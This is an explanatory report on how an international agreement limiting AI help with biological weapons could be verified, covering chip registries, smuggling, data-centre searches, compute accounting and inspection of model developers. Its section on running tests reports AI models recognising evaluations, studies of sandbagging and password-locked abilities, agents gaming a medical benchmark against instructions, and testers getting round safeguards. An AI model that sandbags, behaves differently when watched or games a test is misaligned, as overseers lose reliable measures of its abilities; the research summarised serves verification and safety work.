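A site of that size needs a substation and rows of cooling units, which a satellite can photograph. The pictures don't show what the chips are computing, and plenty of factories also draw 45 megawatts. An operator willing to wait a year could also complete the same run with about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so 14,000 of them could finish it in 90 days. The operator might also divide the chips among several buildings. A search for sites this large would miss small training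 runs for specialised biological models.

### Counting chips at the source

Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Production for notable AI models is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* traces almost all of their computing power to a single foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies to sell) in Taiwan. The most advanced production lines also need lithography machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, can supply. Scher and Thiergart think tracking these machines could probably prevent covert chip production for years.

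Five companies design most AI chips. Analysts compare their products in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, 65.5% of the five companies' total, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000 and Amazon 221,000. Huawei, the only Chinese company of the five, shipped 132,000.

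A few companies own most of these chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the chips are often used by other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. A verifier with only a list of owners would therefore end up at a cloud company, which has the building and the electricity meters but may not know what its customer is training.

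Public sales figures are too rough to reveal a violation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers shipments from company revenue, analysts' estimates and news reports, and its figures are typically accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. By November 2025 manufacturers had delivered roughly 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A 1% error in that total would be 150,000 chips, nearly five times what the example run needs.

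The verifier would need the manufacturers' records of each chip. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry in which owners report which chips they have and where they keep them, and update the registry whenever a chip changes hands. They think governments could set one up in less than a year. New chips would enter the registry at the factory. Chips already in use would be harder to register because nobody had tracked them centrally when Scher and Thiergart wrote, so the registry would have to begin with what owners admit to having.

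### Smuggled chips

Violations of American export controls show how chips can go uncounted. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have continued to supply Chinese buyers. In 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman in Texas, pleaded guilty after he and his company exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a related operation, prosecutors said, workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

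In a larger case, still unproven, American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men in March 2026 with sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese buyers through shell companies in Taiwan, according to the commentary site Agent Phenomenology. Assuming the servers cost $50,000 per chip, the shipments would have held about 50,000 chips, more than enough for the example run.

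The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's estimates for China leave out smuggled chips, which are the ones a verifier would most want to count.

Chips tend to become hard to trace after the first sale. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the equipment can change hands several more times before anyone uses it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs identity checks like those banks make on their customers, both to enforce its existing export controls and to learn how buyers get round them. Under a treaty, the receiving state would also have agreed to inspections, so the verifier could look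 for the chips at their destination as well as asking the seller. But a state that wanted to cheat could give its smugglers far more help than a private trader has.

### Matching chips to declared sites

Scher and Thiergart's low-tech approach would work with existing equipment. States declare the data centres that hold AI chips, inspectors check a random sample of the chips at each one, and cameras and controls at the perimeter show whether any chips leave between visits. The main obstacle is political, because the host state must let foreign inspectors in.

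Sampling works well for checking registered chips. If someone secretly removed 32,000 registered chips from a world stock of 15 million, inspectors who asked to see about 1,400 registered chips chosen at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that was missing. A chip is either in its rack or not, so inspectors have little to interpret. A missing chip isn't proof of a violation, though, because operators scrap broken chips and move working ones. Inspectors would have to clear up many innocent gaps. Sampling also can't detect chips that never entered the registry.

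A chip could instead report its own location. A server at a known place sends it a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Its operator can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The chip proves its identity by signing the reply with a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware. Anyone who extracts the key can have another machine reply from the approved site while the real chip works elsewhere.

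The H100 already has a private key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a leading state. They expect more secure chips to take at least two years. A faster option is to put a small secure processor beside each existing chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install, which would require finding the existing chips first.

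Location checks have so far been a matter of American export policy. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on exported advanced chips, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea. That same month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that can show customers where their chips are. No American law required location checks at that point, and the software was optional, so it was of little use against customers involved in smuggling. The H20 dispute suggests that a treaty would need a design that both sides had examined, because a feature that one government imposes on another's computers looks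 like sabotage or spying.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Outsiders can already learn a lot about large data centres. Researchers at Epoch AI find them through company announcements, news reports, social media and satellite images, then estimate each site's power and computing capacity from permits and pictures. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covered 99 sites. Their computers could draw 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads raise the total to 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice New York City's peak demand. The table lists the five with the most power, along with a Chinese site that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimated partly from its cooling equipment. The last column applies the earlier formula at 40% utilisation and treats each H100-equivalent as one H100.

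| Site | Chip owner | Power for computers (MW) | H100-equivalents | Days to complete the 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 2 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 3.5 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 2.8 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 3.8 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 3.8 |
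| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 36 |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites in its database in September 2026 had 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Coverage was incomplete even though the sites' owners mostly did not try to hide them. A verifier would have to account for the remaining 56%, which was probably missing for innocent reasons in most cases.

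Electrical power is an uncertain guide to how much computing a site can do. Horinger has about 2.1 kilowatts of electrical power for its computers per H100-equivalent, and Colossus 2 has about 0.84. Before cooling, the example run would therefore need 67 megawatts on equipment like Horinger's and 27 megawatts on equipment like Colossus 2's. A search for sites above 45 megawatts could find a site with the first kind of equipment and miss one with the second. Intelligence agencies can look for unexplained demand on a power grid. They would not find a site with its own generators this way, although an infrared camera might detect its heat.

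A government could hide a site by putting it underground, disguising it as a factory, or splitting it into many small pieces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats satellite pictures and inspections of suspect sites as supplements to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart think searching for sites may work for data centres with more than 50,000 chips, but they consider tracking the chips more reliable. The example run uses fewer than 50,000 chips.

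Hiding a site also involves the construction firms that build it and the suppliers of its transformers, cooling units and network equipment. Sellers' records exposed Iraq's growth medium in 1995, and similar records could reveal a cluster if its suppliers were willing to share them. Baker and colleagues also propose letting employees see parts of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the verifier regularly in person, so that they could report any false statements they noticed. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to the first version of Google's Gemini, excluding many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

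Whistleblower programmes, interviews and espionage need no new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain. The Soviet biological programme, despite its size, ran for some 15 years before Pasechnik defected. A secret training run could involve a far smaller, carefully chosen group, and Baker and colleagues expect such runs to need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

### What the declared chips are running

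A violator may not need a hidden site, because the run of 10²⁶ operations, spread over 90 days, would use only 2.2% of the capacity of Colossus 2. To rule it out, a verifier would have to account for almost everything else the cluster did in that time. Epoch AI reports that data centres typically use only 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. An operator would therefore have ordinary explanations for a gap much larger than 2.2%. A higher threshold would make verification easier, since a run of 10²⁷ operations would use 22% of the cluster's capacity over the same period and a run of 10²⁸ would exceed its capacity.

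Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, describe this task as compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips did, the verifier checks the declarations, and any unexplained chip time must be too short for a forbidden run. Several methods could help with this accounting.

| Method | What it could show | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Power and heat sensors | How hard the chips are working and perhaps whether they are training a model or answering users | Meters exist, but the analysis is unlikely to withstand deliberate disguise |
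| Network taps | Samples of the data that servers or chips exchange | Proposal. The most complete version needs new hardware next to the chips |
| Re-running sampled work | Whether a declared run produced the declared result | Researchers have published methods as well as ways to fool them |
| Attestation | Which code, data and model a chip used | Limited open-source version. A record that an operator can't edit is a proposal |
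| Limits on connections between chips | That small groups of chips are not working together on one large run | Needs minor changes to existing technology |

Verifiers can check a declared training run by re-running part of it, because developers save snapshots of a model during training. The verifier picks a stretch between two snapshots at random, repeats it with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the second snapshot. The two may differ slightly for harmless reasons, so the verifier has to allow some error, and a developer may be able to construct a false history that falls within it. Even a perfect match would show only that the declared run took place. Other chips in the building could have been doing something else, so Baker and colleagues combine this method with sensors.

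Deploying those sensors would be a large project. A verifier might need one for every chip, or millions in total, to keep the margin of error small. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Network taps give more detail, but they are useless if the data is encrypted and the operator keeps the key.

Attestation, a signed statement by hardware or software about what it is or has run, could give the verifier the fullest view. It depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. That software can record what the chip does and sign the record. Baker and colleagues explain how a chip could certify that a model came from particular code and data, and how to stop an operator from deleting an inconvenient certificate.

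The chip itself is the weak point. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The verifier also may not trust the manufacturer, a serious problem if a Chinese inspector has to rely on an American chip or an American inspector on a Chinese one.

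Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler physical restriction for chips meant only to answer users. Chips training a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data about how to adjust it, while text answers contain little data. An operator could wire chips together in groups of 128, for example, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside it. The groups could still serve users but would be very inefficient at training a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the wiring and keep monitoring it, but they wouldn't need to see any code.

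After establishing what a cluster ran, a verifier still has to determine whether that computation was allowed. In one of Baker and colleagues' examples, an operator accurately declares training data that contains forbidden biological sequences and hopes the verifier won't notice. To catch that, someone has to test the data or the finished model, and the operator wants to keep both secret.

### Checking secret work

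A cluster holds secrets that are unusually easy to steal. A trained model may represent billions of dollars of work, but anyone who copies its files can use it without the cluster that produced it. The same machines may hold users' private data, and armed forces or intelligence agencies may be among the customers. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, unrestricted access would quickly exceed the monitoring that a state can tolerate. A cluster's location is less sensitive. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

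*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to check the files without showing them to anyone. The method uses cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that a computer calculates from files. Changing a file would change its string, but nobody can work out the file's contents from the string.

As a cluster runs, its hardware computes strings, called commitments, from the code, data and models involved, and the verifier receives only these strings. Later the operator supplies the files to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard together. Computers there recalculate the strings to confirm that the files are the originals, then run the verifier's tests on them, and only the results leave the building. The tests can stay secret too, so that the operator can't prepare a model to pass them.

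Harack and colleagues suggest two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some current AI chips that lets a program process data without revealing it to the parties involved. The other adds new devices to the cluster's network to make commitments about all the traffic. These devices would not rely on the security of the AI chips, but nobody has established what they would cost or how long they would take to install at scale. Either way, both states would have to inspect the hardware and monitor it continuously, because an operator could otherwise route work around it.

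The operator also has reason to fear the verifier's equipment, since a power sensor or network tap could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides approve simple, public designs, take apart randomly chosen devices and limit how much data each device can send. The verifier would provide and run the computers in a secure cluster that analyses the evidence, while the operator would control everything that leaves the room. The operator might have to line the room with metal to block radio signals.

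Parts of this have worked on a small scale, though the neutral data centre is still a proposal. In a pilot, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Like the trial inspections of the 1990s, the pilot involved only willing participants and did not test the method against anyone trying to cheat.

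Governments can also reduce the problem by building AI facilities away from advanced military equipment and other sensitive sites, as Harack and colleagues advise. A cluster in its own compound has low integration in Vaynman and Volpe's sense, at least physically, and inspectors can walk through it without seeing anything else of military value. A separate site doesn't help if the work the chips are doing is itself secret.

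### Three designs compared

| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main idea | Track chips from the factory, then show that they had no time for a forbidden run | Build six largely independent layers: chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Commit to the files used and test them in a neutral data centre |
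| Access assumed | Inspectors enter data centres, count chips and install cameras | Devices attached to chips, contact with staff, and some espionage without consent | Joint inspection and continuous monitoring of all the hardware involved |
| Ready now | Registry and visits | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Confidential computing on some chips |
| Needs development | Secure location reports and most other technical checks | Robust chip features, taps and sensors | New network devices and the neutral data centre |

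All three designs focus on chips, because chips are easier to find and count than data or algorithms. None relies on satellites alone, and all assume that a powerful state may try to cheat. This agreement is not fully independent, because the designs share authors. Aaron Scher is also an author of the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage is an author of both that report and Baker and colleagues' working paper. The working paper had not gone through formal peer review.

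Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering could each verify compliance if fully carried out. Harack and colleagues would use these methods alongside technical checks, but think they are too unreliable, and too much of a security risk, for an agreement to rely on them alone. The Soviet record supports Harack and colleagues' more cautious view.

Access and technology can partly replace each other. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical inspection can often make up for missing technology, so a state that admits inspectors doesn't have to wait for secure chips. Harack and colleagues aim for an agreement that could cover even military and intelligence work. They deliberately assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres and that the computing power needed for a given ability will fall quickly. These assumptions make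 the technical task much harder, but a scheme that works under them would also work under easier conditions.

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified if states introduced them today, but could be after five years of serious effort, or "a few years", as they put it elsewhere. They think engineers might design, build and deploy some devices outside the chip in as little as several months, whereas Scher and Thiergart allow two to three years for their secure processor. These are expert judgements about equipment that nobody has tested at scale against a hostile state. The estimates also depend on governments paying for the work and opening their data centres. Baker and colleagues give no date and say that confidence in verification depends on progress with a list of unsolved engineering problems.

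## Checking the companies that develop frontier models

Inspectors can tell from a cluster's records that a company trained a large model, but not whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. To find that out, they have to go to the developer, which holds the model and the logs of how people use it. Frontier developers are few and easy to find, so inspectors could visit them all, but interpreting what they see there is harder.

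### About a dozen developers

The number of frontier developers depends on how far a company can trail the leader and still count. A strict count includes five companies, all American (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI). At least four have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, although Google does much of its AI research in London. A looser count adds six Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Zhipu AI) and Mistral in France. An agreement between the United States and China would cover eleven of these twelve companies.

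Forty visits a year would allow at least three to each company. With every company visited, the chance of detection in the earlier formula depends only on q, the probability that a visit to a violator reveals the violation. This probability is high for a missing chip but could be low for a dangerous ability inside a model, and much of the work described below is an attempt to raise it.

The formula still gives zero for an undeclared developer. A government could secretly train its own model, and finding it would depend on the checks on chips and clusters. It could also adapt an existing model for its own laboratories, which takes far less computing power and might leave nothing for those checks to detect.

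### What an inspector could examine

| Evidence | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Which data and how much computation produced the model | The developer writes them, so they need checking against the cluster |
| Tests of biological capability | Which questions and tasks the model can handle | A low score may reflect a poor test |
| Safeguards against misuse | Whether filters stop harmful requests | Users keep finding new ways round them |
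| Customer vetting | Who can use versions with fewer restrictions | False identities, and institutions with both civilian and military work |
| Usage logs | What people asked for and how the company responded | They contain private data, and the purpose of a request is often unclear |
| Security of the parameters | How hard it would be to steal the model | A thief's copy leaves the original in place |

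Usage logs can reveal a project before anyone enters a laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support weapons work, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes one case, a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can lead to better vaccines. The application suggested the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

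An expert quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* said it was unknown whether the research was meant for weapons. An inspector with the same log would also find it hard to judge purpose, a long-standing difficulty under the Convention, but would have more evidence than a fermenter provides, because the log recorded what the applicant wanted to do and where.

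A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, describes five levels of protection for them. A company at the fourth level could probably stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's voluntary safety policy names that level in its recommendations for the industry. A domestic regulator could check whether a company meets it, but an inspector from a rival state is badly placed to do so, because the inspector's own government may be the most likely to steal the weights.

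### Choosing the claim

Inspectors need a claim that evidence could contradict. "This model does not make biological weapons more likely" is too broad, because its truth depends on who uses the model and what else they have. Inspectors can more easily check that a model without its filters scores below a stated level on a stated test, or that every request from the public passes through a filter. Checking these narrower claims proves less about the risk of biological weapons, a tradeoff common to rules on inputs generally.

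Developers currently choose most of these claims themselves and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists revisions since the previous report to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons and to its rules on redaction and review. There can be good reasons for such revisions, but an inspector who compares two reports has to check whether a model that passed both times passed the same test.

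### Getting access

An ordinary account is the least demanding form of access and lets an outsider test the product as customers see it. To learn what a model can do if its safeguards fail, the tester needs a version without filters or the training that makes it refuse. Further access could include the developer's internal test results, interviews with staff and permission to retrain the model.

Much of this material is sensitive because it could reveal company secrets or help an attacker. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves out both kinds of detail. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes a way to divide such material. It recommends that public reports describe the type of test and include one example question, leaving out hazardous details such as the name of the virus if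 necessary.

That is enough for a reader to understand the method but not to check the result. An inspector would need the full questions and answers, which a government might hesitate to show to a rival. Managed access could help, for example by letting the inspector read the material in a guarded room, or send in questions and receive only scores. The company still selects the documents and sets up the model version to be tested, so an inspector has to look for omissions as well as errors.

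### Running the test

A capability test is better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model answers hard questions correctly without having seen the answers, it has the ability being tested. A low score, however, may result from badly worded questions, too little computing time or the absence of software that a determined user would add. A developer in breach of a limit on capability wants a low score, and low scores are the easiest to get by accident.

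Scores can also be too high. *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* (Jung, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can draw conclusions from medical research on the web. The answers to its more than 9,000 questions come from published expert reviews. The agents searched for those reviews against their instructions, and an agent that finds the review only has to copy its conclusion. A biological test with web access could overstate a model's scientific reasoning in the same way.

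A harder problem is that models sometimes recognise a test. The tester will overestimate the safeguards if the model then refuses more requests than it would in ordinary use, and will underestimate its abilities if it gives worse answers. Anthropic writes that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe", a limitation it lists in a part of its August report on models acting against their developer's wishes. A model may suspect a test without saying so, and Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on estimating this unstated awareness.

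A dishonest developer could also produce this behaviour on purpose. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) instructed two leading models of the time to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, and the models did so while still scoring as well as before on harmless questions. They also trained models to hide particular abilities from anyone who didn't supply a password. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, using software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running.

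In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. Questioning the models from outside failed against those that imitated a weaker model well. Retraining worked better, and a single correct example of a task was enough to restore the underperforming models' full performance. But retraining sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove deception.

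This is a reason to give inspectors access to the weights. An inspector who can only send questions may be unable to tell a weak model from a capable one that underperforms when tested, while one who can retrain the model has a reasonable chance of finding out what it can do. The inspector could retrain it inside the company, or in a neutral data centre of the kind Harack and colleagues propose, without ever taking the weights away.

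### Matching the tested model to the one in use

A test provides no evidence about the public product if the company tested a different model. A cryptographic commitment to the weights can identify the tested file, and attestation could then show that the company's servers run the same file. Outsiders can also compare the public product's answers with those of the tested model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent repeated questions to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and compared the answers with those of the originals. Eleven services gave a detectably different pattern of answers. The differences may have had innocent causes, such as compressing a model to save money. The method needs a trusted copy of the original, which an inspector of a private model would have to get from the developer.

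The same weights can also run with different safeguards. For eleven months from May 2025, a setting intended for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological filters on the platforms where contractors rated its models. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a French article on the August report, reports almost 133 million exchanges and a pool of about 50,000 contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting also switched off the logging, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts.

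Anthropic later used one of its models to search those transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards, and 62 from other sources. A manual review of those 62 and a sample of 30 from the deliberate attempts found no clear case of malicious use, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

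The vetting of contractors was also weak. Outside firms recruited them, and Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these firms before April 2026. That month, contractors at a data-labelling firm obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to low but not negligible, and said that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely. An inspector who tested only the public product during those eleven months would have missed the gap. To find it, the inspector would have needed a list of every route to the model and would have had to send a test request through each.

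### Testing again after updates

A test result can go out of date when the company retrains the model, changes a filter or connects the model to new software. It can also go out of date when users find better ways to question an unchanged model. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its review of part of the February report in May, but Anthropic already had a newer model, Mythos Preview, by April. An inspectorate that took three months to check each model would often publish its findings after the company had developed a newer one.

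A rule could instead require a new test before any release and after any change above a stated size. The company would have to report such changes, and the inspector would need a way to detect unreported ones, such as a surprise comparison of the weights with the commitment on file. Models that a company uses only internally need the same tests and checks, since staff can misuse them and thieves can steal them.

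### What outsiders have checked

Developers supply most of the public evidence on biological risk, including counts of blocked users and claims about how well filters work. Outsiders have also run checks, but some could see more than others.

In 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report. SecureBio called the review "the first of its kind", according to *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, a collection of biosecurity news from Homeland Security Newswire. Unlike readers of the public version, reviewers with the full text can judge whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion. However, they are assessing the company's argument rather than testing the model afresh. SecureBio also has a working relationship with Anthropic. *SecureBio*, an online guide to one of the company's models, lists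 several biological tests that the two organisations share because SecureBio helped to develop them. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few organisations have the expertise to review this material, but a verifier working for a treaty would need to be more independent of the company.

One case outside biology is good evidence that such a reviewer can publicly disagree with the company that provides the access. Anthropic argued in the same February report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public text, and published an updated review alongside the original.

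Outside review is not yet routine, and Anthropic's policy commits the company only to working towards it. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Government institutes have tested models themselves. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published joint tests of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering its biological abilities among other things. The American testers tried publicly known methods of getting round its safeguards, and most attempts succeeded. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute examined the company's biological safeguards in 2025, with access to unreleased prototypes and to models without some of the usual restrictions, and sent back more than a dozen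 reports of weaknesses. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says its experts found ways round the safeguards of every system they tested. The time this took for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. That is a large improvement, but a determined state could spend longer than that on the task.

Individual scientists have also tested chatbots, some as consultants to the companies. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation in which several of these scientists described detailed and dangerous answers. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one company added safeguards after his test but that he thought them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information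 and did not enable real-world harm. Transcripts alone cannot settle this disagreement, which is about what a reader could do with the answers in a laboratory.

### Whether the tests measure the danger

By early 2025 AI models were beating specialists on written tests. A co-author of the main laboratory trial writes in METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialities. The questions are difficult enough that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own fields, according to figures that Epoch AI quotes. But a person who gets good advice from a model still has to carry it out in the laboratory.

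Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 could use only the internet. From June to August 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks with a harmless virus that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and, before being assigned to groups, in how to use AI models.

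Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with numbers this small, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the evidence from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. People in the AI group did get further, and their completion rate was higher for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

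The trial used models from mid-2025 without the classifiers that normally block hazardous questions. Testing them this way suits a rule on capability, but the result is too imprecise to enforce one. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% at the usual significance level. Such a trial would also take months. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, half a year after the last session, and the developers had released newer models by then.

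In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. It concentrates on a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a list and join them in the laboratory. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original paper counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 made the correct product, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill.

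The laboratory notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 used a wrong combination and four used the right pieces with the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. The success rate for the practical work was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have made the product. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at practical work. Even so, bad advice from the models explains part of the trial's result.

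Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial is therefore weak evidence about current models. By early October 2026, nobody had published a comparable randomised trial of 2026 models. Better advice on choosing DNA may also not lead to equal gains in the laboratory.

Biologists disagree about how much a lack of practical experience prevents misuse. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares laboratory work to surgery or plumbing, which people learn from a mentor and through repeated failure. A student can need more than 50 attempts just to move a small amount of liquid accurately. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. Each side can cite the trial, in which more than nine in ten beginners failed but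 five people completed the core sequence in eight weeks with no teacher and no AI.

The dispute is about beginners, whose skills are closer to a terrorist group's than a government's. The Soviet programme had skilled laboratory staff. A state would want AI to speed up expert work or suggest agents that its scientists had not considered, and a trial with undergraduates does little to measure either. Anthropic tests separately for help with novel weapons, but much of the evidence is the judgement of a few specialists. A rule based on tests with beginners could clear a model that is of real use to a weapons institute.

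### Binding duties and voluntary pledges

| Measure | What it provides for | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can demand documents, test models and impose fines | Binding. The enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
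| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits | Audits begin in 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary. Signed on 29 September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators work inside the company | Voluntary pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026 |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many as the example run in the cluster calculations. Developers of such models must test them, protect them from theft and reduce serious risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it, including its source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

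The Commission is a foreign authority for most frontier developers, so its powers are the closest existing arrangement to international inspection of AI companies. Developers accept these powers as a condition of doing business in Europe, and a company can avoid them for a particular model by keeping it off the European market. The Act also does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. In early October 2026 the powers were two months old, and it was too soon to judge how well they work.

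California's law makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any. It also protects employees who report dangers. A second California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but an inspector of training records would need much more. Illinois's audits would provide an independent check, but only starting two years after California's duties began. The federal government may also challenge the state laws, because a December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to contest state AI regulation in court.

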